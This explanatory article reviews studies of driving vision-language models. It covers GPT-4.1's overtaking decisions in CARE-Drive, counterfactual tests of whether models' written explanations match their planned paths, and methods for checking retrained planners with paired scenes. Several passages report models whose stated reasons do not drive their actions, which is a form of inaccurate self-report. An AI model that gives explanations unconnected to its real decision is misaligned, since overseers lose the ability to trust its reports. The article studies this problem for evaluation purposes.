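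The researchers ran GPT-4.1 in further scenes to choose between the two reasoning formats. With an oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds from a collision and no limit on the explanation, the model overtook in 28 of 30 runs when it compared branches and in 9 when it reasoned step by step. The researchers judged the higher figure closer to the experts' view and used branches from then on.

However, the experts had judged a road with an empty opposite lane, so their answers do not show what a car should do when a vehicle is approaching. They also support overtaking less strongly than *CARE-Drive* suggests when it describes "a clear majority". *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), the preprint of the interview study, records only six of the 18 experts as saying that the car should overtake, and most only predicted what would happen.

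Choosing the prompt for its agreement with the experts also inflates the measured agreement. A fair measurement would need new scenes with expert answers that were not used to choose the prompt.

### CARE-Drive: varying the scene

In the second stage, the researchers kept GPT-4.1, the branch format and the image of an oncoming vehicle, and changed the accompanying text. They combined five times to collision, three waiting times, a vehicle behind or none, a passenger in a hurry or not, and a short or unlimited explanation. That makes 120 combinations, or 3,600 answers at 30 runs each. They summarised the answers with a logistic regression:

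P(overtake) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

x = −1.95 + 3.02·T + 1.33·B − 0.87·U − 0.05·F − 4.18·L

T is the time to collision with the oncoming vehicle, rescaled so that 1.7 seconds is 0 and 8.5 seconds is 1. F is the time spent behind the cyclist, rescaled so that 12 seconds is 0 and 24 seconds is 1. B is 1 if a vehicle is behind the car, U is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and L is 1 if the prompt asks for only a few sentences of explanation. When all five are 0, the probability of overtaking is 12.4 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing one factor.

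| Change | Effect one would expect | Probability of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision rises from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds | Increase | 74.3% |
| A vehicle is behind the car | Increase | 34.9% |
| Waiting time rises from 12 to 24 seconds | Increase | 11.9% |
| The passenger is in a hurry | Increase | 5.6% |
| The explanation must be short | None | 0.2% |

GPT-4.1 clearly responded to the oncoming vehicle, the factor that matters most for safety. But the regression smooths over some irregularities. After waits of 18 or 24 seconds, the model sometimes overtook less often as the time to collision increased beyond the middle of the range.

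The model's response to a vehicle behind is less convincing than it appears in the table. In the first stage, with the opposite lane empty, a vehicle behind reduced overtaking from 23 to 12 runs out of 30, whereas in the second stage it increased overtaking.

Mentioning that the passenger was in a hurry more than halved the model's odds of overtaking. This was the wrong effect, because a hurry is not a reason against overtaking, even if safety can outweigh it. The model may have treated the mention of time pressure as a warning about risky driving, but the experiment cannot show whether it did.

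Waiting time had no measurable effect, but the test may have missed one. The researchers assumed that cyclists become uncomfortable after a car has followed them for 10 seconds and that drivers become impatient after 15. The shortest wait in the test was 12 seconds, which was already past the cyclist's limit.

The length of the explanation had the largest effect. With 8.5 seconds to a collision and a vehicle behind, the formula gives a 92 per cent chance of overtaking if the explanation can be any length and 14 per cent if it must be short, even though the situation on the road is the same. Responding to this irrelevant factor is at least as serious a failure of tracking as ignoring the passenger.

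Answer length also causes a practical problem. In the first stage, answers with no length limit took about 17 to 20 seconds, so an oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds away would have passed before the model finished answering. Short answers took 4 to 6 seconds, but with them the model almost never overtook when a vehicle was approaching, however far away it was. The researchers used short answers when they connected the model to a simulated car. The car overtook on the empty road and stayed behind when a vehicle was coming, which shows that it can carry out the model's decisions but not that the model judges gaps well.

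*CARE-Drive* gives good evidence that reasons in a prompt can change a general-purpose model's decision, and that the model responds to some reasons much better than to others. But it tests only one scenario and does not change any training objective.

### Do explanations match what drives the choice?

The researchers checked 360 of GPT-4.1's explanations from the first stage, and every one acknowledged that crossing the double line was illegal, whichever option the model chose. Mentioning the law does not show how much it influenced the choice. The same question applies to Alpamayo-R1 and similar driving models. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, notes that in some designs the text and the path come from the same image features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

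Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation affects its planned path in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They edited the explanation, let the model plan again from the same images, and measured how far the path moved on average. They then subtracted the movement caused by rewording the explanation without changing its meaning. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The last column shows how often the path planned with the unedited explanation ended on the side, left or right, that the model had stated.

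| Model | Decision rewritten | Explanation deleted | Cameras blanked | Path on stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's explanations match its paths 89 per cent of the time, but, as with controller B and its headlights, the two agree without one responding to the other. Rewriting the decision in the text moved the path less than deleting the text altogether, and pasting in a decision from another scene moved it only 0.11 metres. The text and the path probably agree because both follow something else, such as the driving instruction that AutoVLA also receives.

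The content of Alpamayo-1.5's text affects its path more, but the side stated in the text predicts the side the path actually takes no better than chance. This measure may be too harsh, because many of the stated manoeuvres are small nudges. On a road that bends right, a car that nudges left within its lane can still end up to the right of its original heading.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to erase the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but the new paths did not always match the manoeuvre in the explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated decision from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed almost the same.

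A weak response to edited text is not always bad for safety. If someone replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "the path is clear" while the cameras still show the pedestrian, the car should ignore the text.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models what would change in a scene if, for example, a green light had been red. It found almost no correlation (−0.1) between correct answers about causes and errors in the planned path, though with so few models the true correlation could lie between about −0.6 and 0.5. The paths are more informative. When the prompt described a changed scene, most models swerved wildly, stopped by default or kept to their original plan, and only one, WiseAD, adapted in proportion. However, the cameras still showed the original scene, so some models may have kept their plan because they relied on the images more than the prompt.

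### Checking a component after its objective has changed

The same approach can show whether a new training objective has worked. Suppose engineers change a planner's reward to penalize crossing a solid line. They build 100 pairs of scenes that are identical except that the line is solid in one and dashed in the other, then run the original and retrained planners on all 200 scenes.

| Planner (invented results) | Passes across a solid line | Passes across a dashed line |
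|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 62 | 65 |
| After retraining, responsive | 20 | 64 |
| After retraining, merely timid | 20 | 22 |

Both retrained planners appear to follow the law equally well in scenes with solid lines, but the scenes with dashed lines show that one has become generally reluctant to overtake. Engineers also need pairs of scenes that separate the reason from the cue that usually accompanies it. Solid lines often mark bends, so some scenes should have a solid line on a straight road with a clear view. Other pairs should differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of a parked car, and the planner should behave the same in both scenes.

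Engineers can test a detector in a similar way. If its new loss gives more weight to objects in the car's path, they can place the same truck beside the road and then across it, with the same lighting and visible size, and compare how often each version of the detector misses it.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, after retraining a planner with an added reward for consistency between the scene, the written reasoning and the path. They used Google's Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to each of 66 recorded scenes. The retrained planner's path responded suitably in 31.8 per cent of the scenes, compared with 24.2 per cent for the same planner trained mainly on path accuracy and 15.4 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5.

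On ordinary recordings from Germany, the new planner's path was slightly further from the human's on average, at 4.32 metres against 4.17. A test that measured only this distance would therefore have favoured the planner that responded less to hazards. But all the planners did badly when both the reasoning and the path had to respond. The new one succeeded in 7.6 per cent of scenes and the other two in about 4.5 per cent, a difference of two scenes. Gemini both judged the responses and labelled the data behind the consistency reward, so its errors may have favoured the new planner.

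When a model drives better after being given a reason, that does not prove the reason caused the improvement, because being more cautious at the right moments may raise the score whatever the reason. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues included controls for this in *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026). They had a vision-language model state facts about a scene, such as a red light or the free distance ahead, and a written rule removed any planned path that contradicted them. This raised the driving score on a set of difficult scenes by 2.4 points. Using facts from the wrong scene gave a score 3.5 points lower than using the right ones. But a control that altered the plan at the same moments without using any facts came within 2.0 points of the score with the right facts, too small a difference to rule out chance.

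With exact facts from maps and annotations, the advantage over such a control was 3.6 points, which was unlikely to be due to chance. Inaccurate facts were therefore part of the problem, and the vision-language model missed about a third of red lights in real scenes. Jain and colleagues also gave the stated facts to two learned components as input, and neither showed a detectable benefit.

Engineers should also repeat the tests for reasons that the old version handled well. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 per cent on the questions in *CausalDriveBench*, while the general-purpose model it is based on scored 70.6 per cent. Formatting may explain part of the gap, since Chembu and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, but they attribute the size of such losses mainly to the rewards used in training for driving.

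Engineers have to avoid using the test scenes to train the planner or to choose between versions of it. If they retrain until a planner passes the 100 pairs with solid and dashed lines, the pairs become part of its objective. The planner may then have learned how to behave only on those roads, and the engineers need new pairs to find out.
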